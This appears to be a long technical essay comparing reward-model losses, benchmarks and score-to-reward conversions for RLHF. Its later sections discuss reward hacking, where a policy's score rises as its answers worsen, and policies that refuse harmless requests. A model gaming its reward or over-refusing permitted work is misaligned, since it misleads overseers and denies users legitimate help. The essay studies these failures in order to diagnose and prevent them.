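A theorem is meant to connect the two outputs. If the attribute ratings tend to rise with the single score $r$, the average attribute score is at least $c\,r - \varepsilon$ for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't guarantee that the two outputs rank responses in the same order. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, responses with single scores of 4 and 2 must have averages of at least 1 and 0, but their actual averages could be 1.5 and 3. The proof also treats the hidden states as given, so it would also hold for two outputs added to a frozen network and can't explain why training them together helps.

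The last theorem does address joint training. More labels carry more information about the network's parameters, so the estimates vary less and predictions improve. Suppose the estimate of some parameter has a variance of 0.25 using comparisons alone and 1 using ratings alone. The best combination of the two has a variance of 0.20. But the theorem assumes that the same parameter value is right for both tasks, which rules out competition between the losses. If the best values differ by 2, the combined estimate is off by 0.4 on average from the best value for comparisons. Its expected squared error is then 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, compared with 0.25 using comparisons alone.

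### Telling help from competition

Comparing the score loss on training pairs and held-out pairs, with and without a second loss, gives a first indication of whether the second loss helps. Suppose a plain Bradley-Terry model has a loss of 0.20 on training pairs and 0.62 on held-out pairs. If adding a second loss changes these to 0.35 and 0.55, it is reducing overfitting. If they change to 0.35 and 0.66, the model has become worse on both sets, and the second task is probably taking up capacity or has too much weight. Accuracy should also be checked, because shrinking overconfident scores can lower the held-out loss without changing which responses the model prefers. If capacity is the problem, the harm should be smaller in a larger network.

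The gradients on the shared parameters show how strongly the two losses conflict. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the score loss and (−1, 1) for the second loss. A small step against the score gradient alone lowers the score loss by an amount proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. Adding the second gradient with weight $\lambda$ changes this to 10 − 2$\lambda$, so the score loss falls a fifth more slowly at $\lambda$ = 1 and stops falling at $\lambda$ = 5. A loss meant to stop the model from fitting noise can be expected to conflict somewhat with the score loss, so the weight should be chosen using held-out results on unfamiliar data.

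The weight needs a proper search that includes zero. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for both methods. Joint training on ratings beat its baselines except at the extremes, where the output with the relatively weaker loss fell slightly behind. The text loss did worse than plain Bradley-Terry at every weight, and they conclude that predicting text conflicts with scoring. But Yang and colleagues had found that even 0.1 was too high. They used 0.001 for a single-layer score output, and in their formula a weight of 1 removes the score loss. The search therefore missed most of the useful range, and in the paper's main results, which use better settings, the text loss beats the plain model in nearly every case.

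A developer should also compare the second loss with simpler remedies on the same data. Dropout produced much of the improvement in the experiments on word problems. With 400,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues reached 76.8% on HHH-Alignment by averaging three separately trained reward models. This improvement was about half the gain from the text loss, and scoring took three times as much compute as with a single model.

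## Comparing losses on the same data

To compare two losses fairly, a developer has to train both models from the same base model on the same prompts and responses, tune them with equal effort, and let them use equal computation to score new responses. The labels are harder to match because regression needs ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss needs comparisons.

One option is to derive the comparisons from the ratings. Both models then learn from the same judgements, but the derived comparisons lose information. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses and found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labelers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The other option, which they recommend, is to collect each kind of label for its own purpose. Any difference between the models may then come from the labels rather than the losses,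 so a complete test of the losses needs both versions.

The labels must also be accurate enough for the loss to matter. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which 70-billion-parameter models trained on any of three noisier public datasets got no more than 60% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs right, while a similar model trained on HelpSteer2 got more than 80% right. None of the changes of loss in this section makes that large a difference for a model of that size.

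### Three kinds of label for the same responses

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Labelers rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, chose the better response, recorded how much better it was, and wrote a justification. Dropping unclear preferences left 6,766 pairs for training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each loss.

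They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, whose overall score is the average accuracy in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies, and Reasoning pairs right and wrong answers in mathematics and code.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
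|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model as judge) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
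| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Verdict only, as text | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

With 2,985 test pairs, the overall score has a standard error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between helpfulness regression and the scaled Bradley-Terry loss is well within the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses everything the labelers recorded, including how strong each preference was. The scaled loss's 1.2-point gain over the plain one supports this. But the margin loss also uses preference strength and gained nothing, so how the strength enters the loss matters too.

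All these scores are somewhat inflated because, for each loss, the team tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best result. They also chose the weights for the five attributes by a grid search on RewardBench, and the weighted combination still scored below helpfulness alone.

The best model was initialized from the regression model and then trained on the comparisons. Training in the reverse order scored 92.2, lower than regression alone. A Bradley-Terry model's scores can lie far outside the range of the ratings, so regression that starts from such a model has a very large initial loss.

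The gain from the second stage seems to come from the new labels. When the team repeated that stage with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. The effect was clearer in a policy trained directly on the pairs with DPO. Its win rate on Arena Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult user requests, was 52.8% with the collected preferences and 47.7% with the derived ones.

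Data cleaning mattered about as much as the loss. Keeping the 10% of pairs on which labelers disagreed most lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Also using all the labelers' judgements, instead of only the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3.

The regression and pairwise models had similar accuracy but scored responses on different scales. The regression model's scores typically lay between 0 and 4, like the ratings. The team made its best pairwise model by moving the two-stage model's parameters further in the direction they had changed during the second stage, which raised accuracy to 94.1. This model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, so a score of 0 is near the top of its range but at the bottom of the regression model's.

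### Why the written justifications did worse

Models that wrote their verdicts read both responses in one prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect this is harder, because the model must judge each response and then compare the two, while a scalar model judges one response at a time. They also suggest that a model can learn why a response is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations.

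The scores by category suggest a narrower explanation, because nearly all of the text models' deficit is in Reasoning. There the verdict-only model scores 90.9 and the justification model 84.9, against 97.9 for the plain Bradley-Terry model. Averaged over Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety, the Bradley-Terry model scores 89.4, the verdict-only model 89.7 and the justification model 89.2. If reading two responses at once were the main difficulty, it should have lowered the text models' scores in those categories too.

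The justifications are a poor guide to mathematics and code. Labelers wrote them about general requests, with little guidance on form, and they average about 100 words. A labeler might write that one response is clearer and better formatted, which is a fair reason to prefer a chat answer but doesn't help find a wrong step in a proof. On Reasoning, the model trained on justifications scored slightly below the untrained base model. On Chat-Hard, the category closest to the training data, it beat the verdict-only model by 2.2 points.

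Training on up to three varied justifications per pair, rather than one, raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1. Training on each pair in both orders added 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset, another domain or more structured justifications could change the result. They also didn't train a model to criticise one response at a time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing a justification from that of the two-response format.

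Other teams' judges on the same base model did better. Skywork-Critic, which also picks the better of two responses, scored 93.3, so judges with this format can score above 90. It was trained on different data, though, so its score is weak evidence about the loss.

### Forty smaller base models

Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 base models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same two sets of labels. They trained each model separately with regression on the five attributes and with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models. Their published results average about 76% for regression and 63% for Bradley-Terry, a gap of 13 points, compared with 0.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

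| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 68.7% |
| Phi-3 small (7B) | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0% | 61.6% |

Many of the pairwise runs look like training failures, so they may not show how a well-trained Bradley-Terry model would perform. In the easy Chat category, every regression model was right on at least 84% of pairs. Nine Bradley-Terry models scored below 70%, and the two largest Falcon3 models were close to chance, at 51% and 53%. The team reports much more overfitting and instability with the pairwise loss.

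The search for a learning rate was even, with ten values for each loss, but several other things differed:

- **Training time.** Regression went through its data twice and Bradley-Terry once. With 64 examples per update, the pairwise models had about 106 updates, the first 20 of them a warm-up at reduced learning rates. Regression had around 600.
- **Dropped pairs.** The comparisons leave out responses that labelers couldn't separate, but the ratings include them. Regression therefore learned from about 20,000 responses and Bradley-Terry from about 13,500.
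- **Richer labels.** Each response had five ratings, while the plain loss used only which response won.
- **Fitted weights.** Regression also had the advantage, described earlier, of attribute weights fitted to preference pairs.

A comparison can still be fair when one loss gets a second pass over the data. Wang and colleagues also trained regression for two passes and Bradley-Terry for one, because a second pass made the pairwise model overfit badly. If one loss allows more training before the model overfits, that is a real benefit of the loss. However, regression also used more compute, taking 24 node-hours compared with 8 for Bradley-Terry, on machines with eight GPUs each.

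The fitted weights are a more serious problem. In the joint-training experiments described earlier, a Gemma 2B regression model trained on the same ratings scored 55.8%. Ahrabian and colleagues got 64.6% with what appears to be the same base model. The nine-point difference must come from the weights or other training choices, and it is a large part of the average gap they attribute to the loss.

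### Why the two studies disagree

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as base models get stronger, which would explain why it nearly disappears at 70 billion parameters. But in their own results, the average gap is larger for the 21 models with at least 6 billion parameters (about 16 points) than for the smaller ones (about 10 points). The smallest models do badly with either loss, which leaves little room for a difference.

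How each team selected checkpoints is a more likely part of the answer. Ahrabian and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on validation data. The published validation set has 352 pairs, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.4 points, and a checkpoint can easily score highest by chance. Wang and colleagues chose by RewardBench score, so an unstable pairwise run would still have done well if any of its checkpoints was good.

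The base model probably matters too, though its effect doesn't vary smoothly with size. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 84.0 before any training as a judge, which was higher than most of the 40 smaller models scored after training. It needed only a small adjustment, and the roughly 50 updates in the pairwise run were enough. A weaker base model has to learn more from the same 6,766 comparisons.

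Together, the two studies favour regression for a developer with a small base model and a few thousand carefully rated responses, because it is easier to train. They don't show that a well-tuned pairwise model would be 13 points worse.

### Verdicts against Bradley-Terry on 400,000 pairs

With more data, text verdicts did better. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The generative model read both responses and answered with one verdict token, without a critique. The table also includes a Bradley-Terry model with the added text loss of Yang and colleagues.

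| Base model and loss | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bradley-Terry | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict token | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Bradley-Terry | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with text loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, verdict token | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

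The Bradley-Terry models beat the verdict models on held-out pairs from the training source but did worse on both unfamiliar datasets. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs would have chosen the model that generalises worse. The GRAM team thinks the pairwise loss lets a strong language model overfit, and that the verdict model's longer, more varied prompts make the task harder to memorise.

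The models also differ in their input format. A Bradley-Terry model takes one response at a time as input, while the verdict model takes the pair in both orders and averages the results, which requires more computation but removes some random error. The experiment did not include a model with a scalar output layer trained on both responses at once, so the advantage could come from the input format rather than the loss.

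The text loss improved the 8-billion-parameter model on all three datasets but made the 3-billion-parameter model worse on all three. A developer therefore can't count on it to help an untested base model, even though earlier experiments with this loss showed gains in nearly every setting.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the GRAM team reports a gain of 11.0 points on RewardBench over the ordinary scalar model. The verdict token accounts for 5.9 of them. The other 5.1 come from two additions: a first stage in which the model learns to write both responses of each pair, without labels, and label smoothing. Smoothing treats every label as if it had, in this case, a 10% chance of being wrong. For two responses with a logit difference of $\Delta$ in favour of the chosen one, the loss becomes

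$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon \Delta$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The extra term stops the gap from growing without limit, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9$, a gap of 2.2. A Bradley-Terry model could use the same term, so a fair test would add it to both models or neither. On its own, smoothing added 0.7 points on RewardBench to the 8-billion-parameter verdict model.

### Why critiques do better on mathematics

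Models trained to write critiques scored lower than scalar models on HelpSteer2, particularly in Reasoning, but have scored higher in experiments on mathematics. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects comparisons in which both kinds of model share a base model. In the generative verifier experiment described earlier, choosing among 16 solutions to grade-school problems gave 93.4% with critiques and about 91.0% with a classifier.

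The difference comes mostly from the critiques used in training. The mathematics verifiers learned from step-by-step checks of solutions. The HelpSteer2 justifications record a person's reasons for a choice already made, mostly about requests unrelated to mathematics. A model trained on them learns to explain preferences, and a short explanation is a much weaker check on a calculation than redoing it.

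The verifiers also had easier conditions. They judged one solution at a time, their test problems resembled their training problems, and they averaged many critiques of each solution. The HelpSteer2 experiment matched the data across losses much more closely, but the mathematics experiment gave the model useful critiques to learn from.

### Newer tests

RewardBench has become less useful for comparing losses because the best models have little room left to improve. By October 2024 the leading scores were around 94. Wrong labels don't explain most of the remaining errors. Ahrabian and colleagues had three people judge 50 of the pairs that their ten best models most often got wrong, and the majority agreed with the official label on 98% of them.

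The source of the test labels can still favour one model over another. On Chat-Hard subsets labelled by people, the best model of Wang and colleagues came within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading model at the time. On subsets labelled by GPT-4, it was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind. The team thinks the gap was larger there because Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4. If the two models had used different losses, a reader could easily have attributed the larger gap to the loss.

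Later benchmarks are harder in different ways. RM-Bench tests subtle differences between responses, mostly to prompts about mathematics or safety. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench and 25,845 test cases from 49 kinds of practical use in another benchmark, RMB. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. Most of its items require choosing the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

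That format is hard to use with judges that compare two responses. *CE-RM* (2026), which trains a judge to score single responses, gives no RewardBench 2 results for pairwise judges because the benchmark isn't designed for them. A developer could compare all six pairs of the four responses in both orders, but that takes 12 judgements, while a scalar model needs four.

On newer tests, the ranking seems to depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares scalar and generative reward models on RewardBench 2, HelpSteer3 and several other recent benchmarks. Scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while generative ones improved strongly between 7 and 32 billion. The comparison is useful for choosing a finished model, but it is weaker evidence about losses because it includes models that other teams trained on their own data.

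None of these newer studies trains regression, Bradley-Terry and text-writing models on the same labels. *RewardBench 2* varies the base model, data and training settings in controlled training runs, but uses only the Bradley-Terry loss.

### A protocol for comparing losses

A developer could run the missing comparison with the public HelpSteer2 data and a base model of about 8 billion parameters.

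1. **Fix the data.** Keep only prompts that have both ratings and a clear preference, and train every model on those responses. Remove the 42 prompts that share wording with RewardBench. (Removing them lowered the best score of Wang and colleagues from 93.7 to 93.3.) Set aside 1,000 pairs for validation, with no prompt in both sets. This reduces the standard error of an accuracy near 80% to 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 for 352 pairs.
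2. **Tune equally.** Try the same number of learning rates for each loss, and let each loss have its best number of passes, from one to three. Choose checkpoints by accuracy on the validation pairs and leave the benchmarks until the end.
3. **Train the models in the table below.** Each row changes one thing.
4. **Repeat the final runs.** Train each chosen setting at least three times with different random seeds, and report failed runs along with the rest.
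5. **Test on unfamiliar data.** Use RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 as well as held-out pairs, and report each category separately.
6. **Count the computation.** Record how many tokens each model reads and writes per judgement. Test critique-writing models with one critique and with many.

| First model | Second model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | Bradley-Terry on pairs derived from the same ratings | The loss, with the same judgements |
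| Bradley-Terry on derived pairs | Bradley-Terry on collected preferences | The labels |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Scaled Bradley-Terry | The strength of preference |
| Regression on these responses | Regression on all rated responses | The value of the dropped pairs |
| Bradley-Terry, one response at a time | New output layer that reads both responses | The two-response format |
| New output layer that reads both responses | Verdict token | The pretrained output layer |
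| Verdict token | Critique, then verdict | The critique |

In the first row, pairs with equal ratings have no winner, so both models should train without them. The regression model should predict only helpfulness, which avoids having to fit weights to combine several ratings into one score.

Two models tested on the same pairs tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the comparison should use only the pairs where exactly one model is right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, only the first model is right on 60 and only the second is right on 40. The first is 2 points more accurate, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{60+40}/1000$, or 1 point. A 2-point gap is therefore near the limit of what the test can detect, even before counting variation between training runs.

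Raychev and colleagues show how much that variation could matter. They made eight comparisons of story-writing policies trained with verdict-only and reasoning judges. When they resampled the judgements between stories, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only five comparisons. Those intervals don't cover retraining, so a new seed could change the results more than the intervals indicate. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training loss, so a developer would have to train a verdict-only judge with reinforcement learning as well to isolate the effect of reasoning.

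A small team can run the whole comparison. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours for 800 runs (40 base models, two losses and ten learning rates), or fewer than 6 GPU-hours per run. An 8-billion-parameter model takes more than their average, and critiques add more compute, but a hundred runs should still take one or two thousand GPU-hours.

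## Using the scores and spotting a badly chosen loss

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy badly, because reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

Suppose a policy gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 4. In best-of-3 sampling, both reward models always pick the same response. In reinforcement learning they lead to different policies. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, this gives:

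| Response | Start | Best of 3, either model | Trained on 0, 1, 2 | Trained on 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 33.3% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Middle | 33.3% | 25.9% | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| Best | 33.3% | 70.4% | 66.5% | 93.6% |

The developer wants the result in the last column if the best response really is that much better. But if the score of 4 comes from a shortcut, or from a loss that keeps widening gaps, the policy has lost almost all its variety for no good reason.

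With Bradley-Terry scores and $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts with two responses equally likely ends up matching the labelers' odds between them. If labelers choose A over C 84% of the time, the gap between the scores is 1.66, and the policy gives A 5.25 times as often as C. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 16 million, so the policy almost never gives C, even though labelers chose it over A 16% of the time.

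### Scores that barely differ

Few training runs reach that final policy, so it also matters how fast the policy moves. If every response had its own logit, the gradient of the expected reward on that logit would be

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. With three equally likely responses scored 0, 1 and 2, the gradients are −0.33, 0 and 0.33. With scores of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, they are ten times smaller, although the order is the same.

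*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models in general. It concerns the variance of the scores across the responses that the policy would write to a prompt. As this variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, and the actual time can be longer.

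If a policy learns slowly because the reward model's scores are too close together, multiplying the scores by a constant fixes the problem only when the reward model compresses them all equally. It doesn't help when the reward model separates unusual responses well but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. For the same reason, two policies can learn at very different speeds from the same reward model.

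In their main experiment, the policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and an existing reward model stood in for human judgement. The team trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by compressing the existing model's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, after the team put all their scores on the same scale.

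| | All pairs from the policy | Half | None | Stand-in, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 100% |

The squeezed model never ranks a pair wrongly, yet quality rose much more slowly with it than with the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model beat training directly on the stand-in's scores. But with longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

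After one epoch, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in quality, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one, an unrealistic case, probably accounts for much of the negative correlation.

The first and third columns are more useful in practice. Both models were trained with the same loss, so changing only the source of the pairs doubled the variance. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback responses would have preferred the third model, but Razin and colleagues found that models with that profile worked poorly for training policies. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the gaps between its scores.

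GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group of responses, so scores of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2, namely −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Small gaps therefore no longer slow training, but if the gaps of 0.1 are only noise, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it would from gaps of 1. The relative spacing still matters, since scores of 0, 1 and 4 give −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, which makes the middle response less likely instead of leaving it alone.

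### Turning each output into a reward

Raw Bradley-Terry scores need a common scale for a value of $\beta$ to be meaningful. The HelpSteer2 models described earlier had score ranges of about 4 and 36 points, so a $\beta$ that suited one would be off by a factor of roughly nine for the other. A developer can sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy, measure the typical spread of scores within a prompt, and divide all scores by that spread before choosing $\beta$.

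An average rating already has a scale, so a developer can use it as it is, but this assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. If bad answers do real harm in an application, the developer might instead value the ratings from 0 to 4 at 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6.5. A response rated 4, 4 and 0 is then worth 4.33, and one rated 3, 3 and 2 is worth 5.67, although both average 2.67. Using such values requires a model that predicts the probability of each rating.

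A verdict probability can serve as a reward directly or as log odds, and the choice matters most near 0 and 1. The probabilities 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but their log odds are 6.9 and 9.2, a gap as large as the one between the log odds of 0.5 and 0.91. With $\beta = 1$, using log odds as the reward makes a response scored 0.9999 ten times as likely relative to one scored 0.999.

For right-or-wrong answers, the probability is a better reward than the log odds, provided it is calibrated. Suppose one policy answers two problems with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.2 of being right, and another answers both with 0.9. The first policy has the higher average log odds, 3.9 against 2.2, but it gets only 60% of its answers right on average, while the second gets 90%. Log odds give the policy a large reward for improving answers that are already almost certain to be right. They are easier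 to justify for preferences, because the Bradley-Terry loss fits them, but a judge's probabilities are rarely accurate enough to justify the extra 2.3 points for going from 0.999 to 0.9999.

Pairwise verdicts don't score individual responses, so the developer has to compute a score from them. The simplest way is to compare every pair of responses in a group and count each response's wins. Eight responses make 28 pairs, which require 56 judgements if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

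### A judge that ranks better than it scores

In *RRC*, a paper on ranking-based reward construction, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same 40,500 preference labels. The generative model ranked responses much better on two benchmarks but was hardly better as a scorer in reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, the policy trained with the generative model won 31.4% of comparisons, against 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model.

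The reward in that test was the probability that a response beat the policy's own most probable answer. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this works badly. First, when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, its probabilities collapse towards 0 or 1, as described earlier. In a related judge that labels one response at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Second, the probability reflects the judge's confidence, which may not match how much better the response is.

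Their remedy uses only the verdicts, in one of two ways. The first compares all eight sampled responses with one another and adds 0.1 to a response's reward for each win. The second compares each response with eight fixed ones, called anchors, which the starting policy generated before training, and adds 0.1 for each anchor beaten. The judge can also produce several votes on each pair. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering. The sizes in the headings refer to the reward model.

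| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | WildBench, 8B | MATH-500, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

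Extra computation doesn't explain the ranking methods' gain. With the 3-billion-parameter judge and as many judgements as the ranking methods used, the probability reward reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. The 30.1% is surprising, because averaging over several critiques should restore a graded score.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The ranking methods compare a response with seven or eight others, while the probability reward compares it with only one, so the gain could come from the larger number of opponents. Averaging the probability of winning against all eight anchors would test this. Turning the scalar model's scores into ranks would show whether ranks help any reward model, but the team also didn't do this. And the generative model learned from the labelers' written explanations as well as their choices, so the two models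 weren't trained on quite the same data.

Counting wins within a group mostly doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. The paper says rewards should reflect that difference and argues that win counts do. But if the verdicts are consistent, eight responses always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether the best is far better than the rest or only slightly better. If the verdicts form a cycle, the optional repair step replaces them with a consistent ranking, which restores the same even spacing. The repair still improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 0.6 and 1.9 points for the two model sizes. Anchors preserve more of the differences in quality, because two similar responses can beat the same number of anchors.

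The paper also describes using anchors as more efficient, but its formulas give 64 comparisons when eight responses are compared with eight anchors, and only 28 when the responses are compared with each other. For eight responses, using anchors saves comparisons only with three or fewer anchors. Training nevertheless took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 hours without. Writing the anchors in advance can't explain the shorter time, since the other method doesn't need any.

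### When the score rises and quality falls

In over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the policy's score keeps rising while its responses get worse. How scores are converted into rewards can affect whether this happens. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a scalar reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, then ran PPO on a 2-billion-parameter policy several times, each with a different conversion of the reward model's scores. A language model then compared each resulting policy's answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length.

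| Reward | Wins | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

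The ranking of responses was the same in nearly every row, since only clipping creates ties, but the results ranged from total collapse to a clear improvement. Clipping limits the reward at every step but still failed, probably because its limits rise with the running mean.

The conversion in the last row is the team's own:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from the starting model. (By default the team averages this over ten such responses, though one was enough.) This is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new response beats the old one. If the old response scores 2, a new one scoring 3 earns 0.731, one scoring 7 earns 0.993, and one scoring 12 earns 0.99995. The policy gains a lot by becoming better than its starting point and almost nothing from extreme scores, which are the least trustworthy.

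The collapse was partly due to the setup. The penalty weight was only 0.005, and in a separate test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the scores but improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues also say that their conversion barely improves a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so it matters less when training stops. On another dataset, one of four base models didn't collapse even with raw scores. The conversion also mattered less under GRPO, which doesn't train a second network to predict rewards, so large rewards can't destabilise training in that way.

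Anyone who compares losses by the policies they produce should therefore tune the conversion and the penalty for each loss. Otherwise a loss may look worse only because its scores are larger.

The loss itself can also make over-optimisation more likely. Besides the varying lengths of hidden states that Hong and colleagues blame, the Bradley-Terry loss weights pairs unevenly. Its gradient on the output layer is

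$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\big(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

so the update is proportional to the distance between the two hidden states. Take a pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a push of 0.7 and a distance of 0.1, and an easy pair that it already ranks correctly, with a push of 0.05 and a distance of 10. The updates have sizes of 0.07 and 0.5, so the easy pair moves the output layer seven times as far. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls this representation distance bias and proposes a normalisation, NormBT, to counter it. Responses that one policy writes to one prompt tend to be similar, so the bias probably weakens the distinctions that reinforcement learning needs most.

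### Tracing a symptom to its cause

A bad loss and bad data can produce the same symptom. The following tests help to tell them apart.

- Responses keep getting longer. In the data, the chosen response may usually be the longer one, as in the dialogue summaries described earlier. In the loss, gaps that never stop growing can turn a slight preference for length into a large reward. First rerun the policy with a bounded reward, which costs less than retraining the reward model. If the growth continues, retrain the reward model on pairs in which the longer response wins half the time. If that stops it, the data were at fault.

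- The policy refuses harmless requests. The data may contain many pairs in which a refusal wins and few in which it loses. Alternatively, a single reward per response may give the policy too little guidance on which words to change, and in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues token rewards prevented most of the damage. Score a refusal and a helpful answer to each of a few hundred harmless prompts. If the refusals score higher, the reward model has learned the wrong ranking and needs better pairs. If the helpful answers score higher and the policy still refuses, look at the spacing of the scores and at how the training algorithm distributes the reward.

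- Nearly all scores sit at the ends of the scale. A loss that rewards only the right verdict makes a judge overconfident, but so many probabilities near 0 and 1 are also correct if the pairs are easy. Take the held-out pairs on which the judge gives one response a probability above 0.99. If it is right on 99% of them, the data need harder pairs. If it is right on 85%, the loss has made it overconfident, and ranking or recalibration should help.

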